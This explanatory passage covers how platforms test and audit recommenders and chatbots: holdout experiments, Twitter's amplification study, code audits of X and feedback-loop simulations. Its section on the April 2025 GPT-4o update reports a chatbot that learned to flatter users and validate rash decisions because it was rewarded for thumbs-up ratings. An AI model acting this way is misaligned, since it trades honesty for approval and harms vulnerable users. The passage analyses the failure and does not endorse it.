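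*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves, for a simplified model of recommendation, that shared data can also make the worse algorithm win. For example, an algorithm might always show whichever video has done best so far, and have settled on one that 5% of viewers click. A rival uses a tenth of its recommendations to try other videos and finds one with a click rate of 8%. If its trials average 5%, its overall click rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 5% = 7.7%, so the rival is better when each algorithm runs on its own data. In a test with a shared log, the first algorithm learns about the 8% video from the rival's trials and shows it every time. It scores 8% and beats the rival, so the company launches it and is left with an algorithm that doesn't try other videos.

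In Li and colleagues' model, the reversal does not occur when the worse algorithm underperforms because it experiments too much. They suggest that companies check overall performance as they expand a test. If it falls while the apparent winner gets more users, the comparison was probably misleading.

A company could avoid the problem by training each version only on its own users' data. Each model then has less data to learn from, and Brennan and colleagues point out that this may hurt one version more than the other, which introduces a new bias. Separate models also cost more to train and store, and large companies run many tests at once. Another approach is to treat only a few users, so that they contribute little to the shared log. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that treated only 10% of users, which limited the leakage,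 though some could remain.

Small tests can miss effects that appear only after launch, because the rest of the platform still runs on the old version. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games company Roblox, describe a redesigned thumbnail format that showed no significant benefit in two rounds of A/B tests but a positive effect after each launch. They suggest that creators redrew their thumbnails once the new format was widespread. They give no figures, so the size of the discrepancy is unknown. Small tests could miss harms for the same reason. For example, if a new formula rewards angry headlines, publishers have much more reason to write them once it reaches all readers than while it reaches only 1%.

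Slow effects need longer tests. A two-week trial of fewer notifications would count the visits lost because people got fewer reminders, but it would miss any goodwill that built up over a year. Some companies therefore withhold a feature from a holdout group for a long time. Facebook showed no adverts to a random group of users in a nine-year experiment described by Brynjolfsson (2025) in *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Researchers measured how much 53,083 people valued Facebook by offering payments for deactivating their accounts, and found no significant difference between those who saw adverts and those who did not. Either the adverts bothered people little, or benefits such as discovering products made up for the annoyance. The experiment measured how much users valued Facebook, so a study of how adverts affected their spending or beliefs would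 have to collect those outcomes separately.

### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed. By 2020 this holdout group had nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. In the journal version, the holdout had about 11.6 million accounts and the comparison group had 46.5 million, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

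The researchers measured reach by counting how many different people saw at least one post from a party on a given day. They used the same half-second definition of a view as Lazovich and colleagues. The amplification ratio compares reach in the two groups:

amplification = (ranked-feed users reached / (4 × holdout users reached) − 1) × 100%

The factor of 4 corrects for the different sizes of the groups. If a party reached 80,000 people with the ranked feed and 10,000 in the holdout, its amplification would be 80,000 / (4 × 10,000) − 1 = 1, or 100%, so ranking doubled its reach. A party that reached the same share of people in both groups would score 0%. The researchers also added a small constant to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

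They applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, using posts from 1 April to 15 August 2020. Every party they compared gained from ranking, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%.

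The prominence of government ministers does not seem to explain this. The results for both countries were similar after the researchers removed leading politicians, and the Conservatives were in power in the United Kingdom but in opposition in Canada.

When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, however, they found no significant link with party. Individual politicians varied widely, from below 0% to 400%. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with a chronological feed and one with a ranked feed, and two politicians from each party. Every politician reaches 10 people in the chronological group and 20 in the ranked group, an amplification of 100%. Party A's politicians reach the same people as each other in both groups, so the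 party's amplification is also 100%. Party B's politicians reach the same 10 people in the chronological group but no one in common in the ranked group, so the party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. The headline finding is therefore about how many people saw anything from a party, and it does not mean that a typical right-wing politician gained more than a typical left-wing one.

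The second part of the study covered links to American news articles in about 100 million posts. Huszár and colleagues used two independent ratings of the outlets' political bias because others at Twitter had worried about relying on one. With AllSides' ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With Ad Fontes Media's ratings, amplification was relatively low for the partisan left, at 10.5%, and for neutral outlets, and it differed little among the other categories. The two companies disagreed most about left-leaning outlets, which Ad Fontes tended to rate as more neutral. The news result is weaker than the result for parties because it depends on which company's ratings are used.

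The researchers also tested the common belief that ranking favours political extremes, and their results did not support it. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than mainstream parties in the same country. The comparison was between parties, though, and moderate parties can also produce hostile posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a later outside audit, used readers' ratings of individual posts. It found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking raised both the partisanship of the posts shown and their animosity towards the other side by 0.24 standard deviations.

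#### Leakage into the holdout

Ranking still affected what people in the holdout group saw. Someone with the ranked feed might see a politician's post because the algorithm recommended it, then repost it. A follower in the holdout group would see the repost in their chronological feed, although it would never have reached them if Twitter had no ranking at all. The holdout group also got personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow.

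Huszár and colleagues expect such leakage to shrink the difference between the groups, so they think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Suppose a party would reach 10% of people if no one had a ranked feed, and reaches 20% of those who have one. Its true amplification is 100%, but if reposts raise its reach in the holdout to 12.5%, the measured amplification is only 60%.

The direction of the error is less clear for the gap between parties. If reposts raised a second party's reach in the holdout from only 10% to 10.5%, its measured amplification would be about 90%, and the two parties would seem to differ even though ranking had treated them alike. Nothing in the study indicates that this happened, but the holdout cannot rule it out.

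#### What the holdout could not explain

Twitter called the cause of these patterns "a significantly more difficult question". It considered amplification a problem if it resulted from how the algorithm was built rather than from how people interacted with it. The holdout compares the entire ranked feed with no ranked feed, so it cannot separate these two causes. Twitter could have narrowed down the cause by switching off individual parts of the ranking, such as posts from accounts a user didn't follow, for different random groups. That still would not have isolated the effect of the politicians' own behaviour, and Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter may explain some of the gap. The company later published some of its code, and outsiders have since run their own experiment on X, but neither was available to readers of the study in 2021.

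Twitter had set up the holdout to improve its ranking and monitor performance. The researchers conceived their study in November 2019, more than three years after the holdout began. They drew up hypotheses about politics, abuse and misinformation, and prioritized politics because better outside data was available for it. Twitter could have refused to publish the results, though the researchers knew of no case in which it had done so.

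### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice, for instance by endorsing a rash decision or encouraging someone's anger.

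OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by having a model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

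The update then went through several kinds of test:

- Offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, along with answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide.
- A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the model seemed to like it.
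- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's required pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Evaluators could test for it by showing a model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and counting how often the verdict improved when the plan was the user's. In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its published principles, and that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

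Their investigation found that several candidate versions reached the A/B tests, and the winner was one employees called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated people too readily. Three employees said this team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy, whereas according to OpenAI, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, some testers had misgivings and the company launched the update because the numbers were good.

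The A/B test probably measured its outcomes correctly, since people did like the flattering version. But the company used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to measure its success. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test, so the test was a poor way to detect flattery. The problem was worse because, as the company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

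Public complaints and two days of monitoring revealed what the tests had missed. OpenAI went back to the March version, which had gains in maths, science and coding it wanted to keep. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the possible harm was serious, but they do not establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused or how much any one update contributed.

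### Monitoring conversations after release

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to have volunteers test some releases before launch.

The company also widened its monitoring. Before the spring of 2025, its investigators had searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. Later that year, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures do not show how many people would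 have had the same signs without ChatGPT. Estimating that would require a comparison group.

A search of this kind finds only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio, a system that summarises how people use its chatbot, partly to find problems nobody had anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Clio*. A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The system turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that lie close together. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the descriptions without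 reading the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a sample of a million real conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Any one of those conversations might have looked harmless, but the pattern across accounts was visible once Clio grouped the conversations.

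The accuracy figure applies to broad topics in artificial text and may not hold for subtler matters, such as whether a user is becoming dependent. The privacy rules also limit what Clio can find, because a serious harm that affects a dozen people may fall below the minimum group size. Lowering the minimum would reveal rarer problems but make individuals easier to identify. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

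Conversation logs also don't show what happens after the user closes the app. To learn how people fared, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have turned to the chatbot more. A company that has only usage data cannot investigate which explanation is right, because its heaviest users look like its most satisfied customers.

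### Effects that nobody chose to measure

OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in GPT-4o before launch, and Twitter could have measured political amplification from 2016, but neither had decided to. A competitor of OpenAI had a test for sycophancy, OpenAI's own rules listed sycophancy as a fault, and the company began adding tests to its process within days of the withdrawal. Twitter already had the holdout, and the politicians' party membership was public.

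OpenAI's researchers had also seen some of the risk to vulnerable users by 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Foreseeing the harm did not tell OpenAI how common it would be, but it was a good reason to start measuring it. OpenAI nevertheless did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024.

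Companies could measure other effects but may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks. A long holdout means withholding a profitable feature from some users for years, and separate training data means slower learning and higher costs. Outsiders have difficulty judging how often these drawbacks justify leaving an effect unmeasured, since companies seldom publish what the alternatives would have cost.

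A company could not measure some effects even with unlimited money and good intentions. If ranking leads newspapers to write angrier headlines, people with a chronological feed read those headlines too, as do people without an account. Comparing two groups of users cannot reveal a change that affects both equally. The company would need a comparable society without the ranking system, which may not exist if the platform is used across most of the world.

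## Reading the code and explaining the model

Outsiders cannot run a company's experiments, but they can sometimes read its code. X is a good test of how much this helps because, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), it was the first very large platform to publish its recommender in such detail.

### What X published

When Twitter released the first version in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The release included code for gathering, ranking and filtering posts, along with the scoring weights for predicted actions, such as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. But Twitter left out the trained weights, which are the numbers inside the neural network that produce the predictions, and the network's training data. Readers therefore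 knew that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, but not what probability of replying the network predicted for any user.

In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted" and incomplete, though he saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were fake. The scoring weights could also soon go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms change such weights often and that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release.

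X published a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited the result, about 615,000 lines of code, by starting where the program assembles the timeline and tracing each decision back to whatever produced it. They found 13 dead ends, where running code depended on something X had not released. How much they could learn varied a great deal from one part to another:

- They could read the age limit in full. The ranking pipeline drops every post more than 48 hours old.
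- They could see that a reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves about 56% of it. But 0.75 is only a default, and X can set another value on the live service.
- All 30 scoring weights had a default of 0. Taken literally, every post would score zero, so the real values must come from somewhere else.
- Filters could remove posts that Grok, X's language model, had labelled as spam. The code did not include Grok's instructions or its definition of spam.
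- A table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds, appeared in the code only as a name.

Reading the code could also mislead. X had left parts of its 2023 system in place, although the 2025 feed didn't use them. An auditor who didn't check whether the code was still in use could have reported a rule that no longer ran.

X then started again with a separate repository, released on 20 January 2026 according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The new code replaced the older ranker with a transformer adapted from Grok, though X (2026) described the model code as example code. In May, X added a small pre-trained model with two transformer layers so that outsiders could run the search and ranking steps without training their own. A much larger release followed on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch,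 reported that it included the scoring weights, the filters and a ranker that people could run outside the company. X also began letting frequent posters download a file of the labels it had applied to their accounts or posts.

This filled some of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code. However, running a published ranker does not prove that the live service uses the same one with the same settings. Musk seemed to accept this in July, when he promised to invite third parties to check that the running system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

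### What researchers learned from it

The code has been most useful for showing which mechanisms exist. In 2023 it contained an explicit boost for paying subscribers. Bekavac and Mayer found that by September 2025 this boost had been removed or was in code that no longer ran. The ranking model instead received the author's paid status as one of its inputs. The model could have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status. Without the trained weights, people would have to measure the effect to find out which.

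The code was much less useful for studying effects. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) notes that outsiders could not replicate the neural network at the centre of the 2023 system, so they could not test how it behaved. The study relied instead on public view counts for each post.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation calibrated with posts about the 2024 American election. They focused on how the score, because it is a sum, lets a post make up for a lack of replies with enough likes. With the 2023 weights, a post with only a 2% chance of a reply scores 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.27. A post with no chance of a reply, but a 40% chance of a like and a 7% chance of a retweet, gets the same score, 0.5 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.07 = 0.27. In their data, among posts with the same total engagement, replies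 made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46% with posts linking to high-credibility sites.

In the simulation, changing the weights, such as by raising the weight on replies, did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts with too few predicted replies or quotes worked better and did not reduce total engagement.

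The simulation tests a component that outsiders could not have altered on the real platform, but its result depends on how well the simulated users resemble real ones. Li and Gao also treat replies as a sign of careful thought, but divisive posts on Facebook reliably attracted comments, which gives reason to doubt this. A rule that requires replies might reduce exposure to unreliable sites while increasing exposure to arguments.

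### Explaining one recommendation

If people cannot read a trained model, they can still try to explain its decisions one at a time. A popular family of methods changes the inputs to a single decision and records how the output changes. LIME, one of the best known, fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another, estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

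Suppose a model gives a post a 15% chance of a click. It uses three facts: the viewer follows the author, the topic matches the viewer's interests, and a friend liked the post. An analyst removes these facts in every combination and runs the model each time:

| Facts left in | Predicted chance of a click |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Author | 3% |
| Topic | 3% |
| Friend | 7% |
| Author and topic | 10% |
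| Author and friend | 8% |
| Topic and friend | 8% |
| All three | 15% |

Together, the three facts raise the prediction by 13 percentage points. To find the Shapley value of a fact, the analyst adds the facts one by one in every possible order and averages the rise that occurs when that fact arrives:

Shapley value = average over all orders of (prediction with the fact − prediction just before adding it)

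The three features can be added in six orders. Adding the author raises the prediction by 1 point in the three orders where the topic is still missing, and by 7 points in the three where it is already included. The author's Shapley value is therefore (3 × 1 + 3 × 7) / 6 = 4. The same calculation gives 4 for the topic. The friend's like always adds 5, so its value is 5. These values add up to 13, and the friend's like appears to matter most.

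The analyst can instead use a simple model, a formula that gives each fact a fixed number of points and is fitted most closely to versions near the original post. If each missing fact divides a version's influence on the fit by four, the best formula gives the author and the topic 5.8 points each and the friend's like 5, so the friend's like now appears to matter least. The simplest method, removing one fact at a time from the full set, gives 7, 7 and 5.

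All of these calculations are correct. They disagree because the author and the topic together add a 6-point bonus that neither adds alone, and a single number per fact can't show that. Shapley values split the bonus equally. Removing one fact at a time counts it twice, so those contributions add up to 19 points instead of 13. The result of the simple fit depends on how the analyst defines "close". If all eight versions had equal influence, it would give 4, 4 and 5, the same as the Shapley values. A company that wanted to play down the role of friends could choose the method that ranks friends last.

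The analyst must also decide how to remove a fact, since software usually has to replace it with another value, such as an average or one borrowed from another user. Different replacements can produce different explanations. Larger models also have too many combinations of facts to run them all. Three facts need eight runs, but thirty would need about a billion, and Li and Gao describe a 2023 ranker with several thousand inputs. The software therefore has to run a sample of the combinations, which adds error.

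Other researchers train a second model to break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then examine which inputs activate each one. In a ranking model, one feature might respond to angry political posts, even though no engineer defined that category. Researchers could then suppress the feature and see which posts moved down the list. Outsiders could try this on the small model that X released, but it has only two layers and may not have the same features as the model that ranks the live feed. Even if researchers found the feature in the live model, they would not know how many angry posts people see, because that also depends on how many are available to rank.

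### From one score to a population's exposure

Explanations of single scores have the same limitation. X designed its 2026 ranker to score each post independently of the posts competing with it, but those competing posts still affect whether the viewer sees it.

Suppose the model predicts that each of 100 students and 100 pensioners has a 15% chance of clicking on the post above, and the explanation lists the same three reasons every time. Because the students follow many busy accounts, higher-scoring posts fill the feeds of 80 of them, compared with only 20 of the pensioners. The post then reaches 20 students and 80 pensioners, although all 200 explanations are identical. Collecting the explanations would not reveal this difference, even if they were all accurate.

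*Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?* (2020) argues that such outcomes depend on data, algorithms and people together, and describes a 2015 study in which Facebook's researchers tried to separate them. They followed news stories through the feeds of 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics, and calculated how many came from the other political side at each stage:

| Stories from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
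|---|---|---|
| If shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Displayed in the feed | 22% | 34% |
| Clicked | 21% | 30% |

The largest drop came from who people's friends were, and ranking made only a small further difference. Facebook may still be partly responsible, because it also suggests friends, and the result applies only to the feed at the time. The researchers needed records of friendships, shared stories, displays and clicks to produce the table, and the ranking code contains none of these.

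### Whether insiders understand more

One hopeful argument is that the opacity of trained models could help outsiders. Engineers who write a program by hand know its logic better than anyone who reads it later, and a company can hide its intentions in the program's complexity. But nobody writes the logic of a trained model, so by this argument, insiders have no distinct advantage in understanding it if outsiders have equal access to the training process.

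Most training algorithms come from standard software libraries, so models differ mainly because of their data. The code for preparing that data is relatively short, and companies usually train models separately from the software that uses them. A small team of auditors could therefore examine how a company collects and cleans its data and what the model predicts, without reading an enormous program. Companies would also find it harder to refuse an audit by claiming that their code was a trade secret. On this view, governments should require such audits, and researchers should worry less about translating a model's calculations into human reasons.

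The claim about understanding is plausible, since Twitter's own researchers could not say why ranking amplified some parties more than others. But insiders can experiment on the system, so they can learn what it does without understanding how it works. Huszár and colleagues did this with Twitter's holdout group, and no outsider could have got the same results by inspecting the network.

Outsiders may not have access even to the records a company keeps. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code could label posts as left, right or neutral and count how many of each it had served to each viewer. These counts would directly measure political exposure, but the logging was off by default, and outsiders could not tell whether X had switched it on. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this.

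"Equal access" would therefore have to cover much more than training, because the scoring weights, spam filters and table of evergreen posts all affect what people see. An audit limited to the training process could miss them. The argument about trade secrets is also weaker for feeds. If a model's value lies mainly in its data, a company has more reason to guard the data, and records of what people read and click are also private. Regulators with legal powers to inspect a system may be able to overcome some of these obstacles.

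### Simpler models

A company could avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read. In the example above, the prediction starts at 2% and rises by 1 point each for the author and the topic, 5 for the friend's like, and 6 more if the author and the topic are both present. Anyone with this short rule can calculate every prediction exactly and see the 6-point bonus that the explanation methods obscured.

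Simpler methods may lose less accuracy than people assume. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of neural recommenders published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Simple baselines outperformed 11 of the 12 recommenders that the reviewers could reproduce. These were academic tests, though, and the methods may compare differently on a live platform with far more data.

Models that rank content at scale are also hard to make readable. A formula with thousands of small weights would be no easier to hold in mind than Burrell's spam filter. The weights can also depend on details of training. For example, engineers often shrink them to keep a model from fitting noise in its data, and this can change which of two inputs appears more important. Finally, a feed has to rank new text and video within minutes of publication, which is hard to do with a short list of rules.

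A more modest option is to keep the predictions complex and make the final choices readable. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, introduce MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change. The last step of X's score is also readable because the company has published the weights, so people can object that a reply should not be worth 27 likes. But reading the weights did not let them foresee the result of Li and Gao's simulation, in which changing the weights barely helped.

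## Models and artificial markets that test feedback between users and rankings

Even with a platform's complete code, researchers would still have to work out how millions of people respond to the platform and how it then responds to them. They can study this feedback loop by building a simplified version of the platform and running it many times from the same starting point. Some simulate the users too, so they can trace a result back to their assumptions about behaviour. Others recruit real people to use a website the researchers control.

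### Two equally good songs

The simplest model of feedback between users and rankings is the Pólya urn. In its textbook form, someone draws a ball at random from an urn, then puts it back along with another of the same colour. The same rule can describe how songs gain plays. Two equally good songs, A and B, start with one play each, and each new listener plays one of them with a probability equal to its share of the plays so far.

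The first listener is equally likely to play either song. If she plays A, it has two of the three plays, so the second listener plays A with probability 2/3. After two listeners, A therefore has three plays with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, B has three plays with probability 1/3, so the probability of a tie is also 1/3. In general, after n listeners, A is equally likely to have any number of plays from 1 to n + 1.

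To see why, suppose this holds after n listeners, when there are n + 2 plays in total and each possible count for A has a probability of 1/(n + 1). A can have k plays after the next listener in two ways: it had k − 1 and the listener played A, or it had k and the listener played B. The probability is

1/(n + 1) × [(k − 1)/(n + 2) + (n + 2 − k)/(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

which is the same for every k.

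Each new play changes the shares less as the total grows. Once the songs have 1,000 plays between them, another play changes A's share by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the share eventually settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. In one run out of five, one of the songs ends up with more than 90% of the plays. If listeners ignored the play counts and chose at random, the songs would each end up with close to 50%.

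The song the first listener picks finishes ahead 75% of the time. Someone who saw only the final chart might conclude that the winner was the better song, although the two were equally good. Even someone who knows the exact rule cannot predict which song will win before anyone has listened.

### Reinforcement that produces one winner

Listeners may choose a leading song more often than its share of past plays would predict, for example because a chart puts it at the top, where people look first. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) describes a common model of this, in which a song's chance of getting the next play is proportional to m^α, where m is the number of plays it already has and α is the strength of the reinforcement. With α = 2, a song that leads by two plays to one has a 4/5 chance of getting the next play, compared with 2/3 in the ordinary urn. The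 chance that the first listener's song also gets every later play is 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × …, or about 54%.

The long-run result depends on α, as *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* sets out:

- If α is below 1, the songs end up with equal shares.
- If α is exactly 1, the shares settle at random values, as in the Pólya urn.
- If α is above 1, one song eventually gets every new play.

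*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves a more general test. If a song with m plays has weight F(m), a monopoly is certain when the sum of 1/F(m) over all m is finite, and otherwise it never happens. One way to understand this is to give each song its own clock, with an average wait of 1/F(m) before the next play. If these waits have a finite sum, a song could collect infinitely many plays in a finite time, and the first song to do so would receive every play from some point on. For F(m) = m², the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so a monopoly is certain. For F(m) = m, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so proportional reinforcement narrowly fails to produce a monopoly.

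A small change in how strongly a chart steers attention could therefore change the kind of market it produces. But these results describe an unlimited number of plays, and near the boundary a song could go out of fashion long before its monopoly became visible. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) uses the urn to model competing firms and describes hierarchical states that appear near this boundary.

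### Simulated users with and without tastes

The urn leaves out personal taste, and all its listeners respond to the same play counts. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, added tastes and personalised recommendations. They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and introduced ten new items at each step. Every user chose one item per step and never chose the same item twice. Users knew most of an item's value to them in advance, but its position in the list also affected their choice:

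appeal = known value × rank^(−0.8)

A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if the tenth was worth more than six times as much. The researchers report that other position penalties gave the same results.

They compared four recommenders with a random ordering and an ideal ordering based on each user's true preferences. Popularity ranking gave everyone the same list. Content filtering matched items' attributes to a user's history, social filtering used the choices of connected users, and matrix factorisation inferred hidden attributes from everyone's choices.

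Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation by pairing each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, then calculating the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. They then subtracted the index the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations, so a positive result means the two users behaved more alike than their tastes warranted.

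Paired users became slightly too alike when the recommenders trained only once, but the effect soon faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step, homogenisation kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour. Popularity ranking had the largest effect on randomly paired users, but the other three recommenders also made them more alike than the ideal one did.

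Retraining may not explain the whole difference. The recommenders that trained only once trained after 50 start-up steps and could recommend only items from that period. Those that retrained began after ten steps and could keep adding new items.

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description without seeking the original code. They ran 400 trials, compared with ten in the original, and got qualitatively similar results. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but both versions assume that tastes never change and that everyone chooses something at every step, however poor the list. Lucherini and colleagues also surveyed 15 simulation studies and found very little consistency in their metrics. Each study of filter bubbles defined the term differently, which makes their conflicting results hard to reconcile.

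Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated users who had no tastes and, as in the urn, posts that were all equally good. In their main simulation, 1,000 agents posted, commented and reacted for 30 simulated days on a fixed network where a few accounts had very many connections. Before commenting or reacting, an agent received a feed of up to 12 posts from the previous 36 hours and picked one at random.

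| Feed | Posts shown at least once | Gini index, posts | Gini index, creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38.5% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Most popular first | 1.8% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Followed accounts, most popular first | 74.3% | 0.84 | 0.73 |

With popularity ranking, all the agents saw much the same few posts, and new posts got few reactions because almost no agents saw them. A post's popularity two hours after it appeared had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure, even though every reaction was random. Collaborative filtering, which recommended posts that agents with similar histories had liked, produced almost no such correlation.

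The last two feeds in the table reserved up to 60% of their places for followed accounts. This kept many more posts in circulation, but it favoured well-connected creators when combined with popularity ranking. The best-connected 5% of creators then reached a share of users up to about 40 percentage points higher than in the chronological version of the same feed. Popularity ranking across the whole platform did not give them this advantage.

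The size of these effects depends on the settings. For example, larger feeds spread exposure more widely, and follower connections no longer moderated the effects of popularity ranking in larger networks.

### When loops homogenise and when they separate

In Chaney and colleagues' model, matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering, made users too alike, whereas the collaborative filter in Morini and colleagues' model spread attention almost evenly. The two findings are compatible because Chaney and colleagues measured how much people's choices overlapped, while Morini and colleagues counted how often each post appeared. Morini's users also chose at random, unlike Chaney's, so the recommender had no shared taste to reinforce. Real users do share tastes, and Morini and colleagues note that collaborative filters are known to over-expose popular items.

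Whether a loop makes people more alike or separates them depends largely on whose choices feed into each person's recommendations. Suppose students and pensioners have identical tastes and choose between the two songs in the urn. If the platform keeps one play count for everybody, both groups end up with the same split. Once the shares have settled, any two new listeners choose the same song two-thirds of the time on average, compared with half the time if they ignored the counts.

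If the platform instead keeps a separate count for each group, each group settles on its own random share, and these shares differ by 33 percentage points on average. Two students still choose the same song two-thirds of the time, but a student and a pensioner do so only half the time. An index of information segregation would show a division between the groups, even though they started with the same tastes. Real recommenders usually fall between these extremes, because they rely most on similar users' choices but also use everyone else's.

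The way people respond to decisions about them can also make them more segregated. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, studied models that predict students' grades. Each simulated student searches the data for a role model with a higher predicted grade, and copies that person's characteristics if the gain outweighs the effort.

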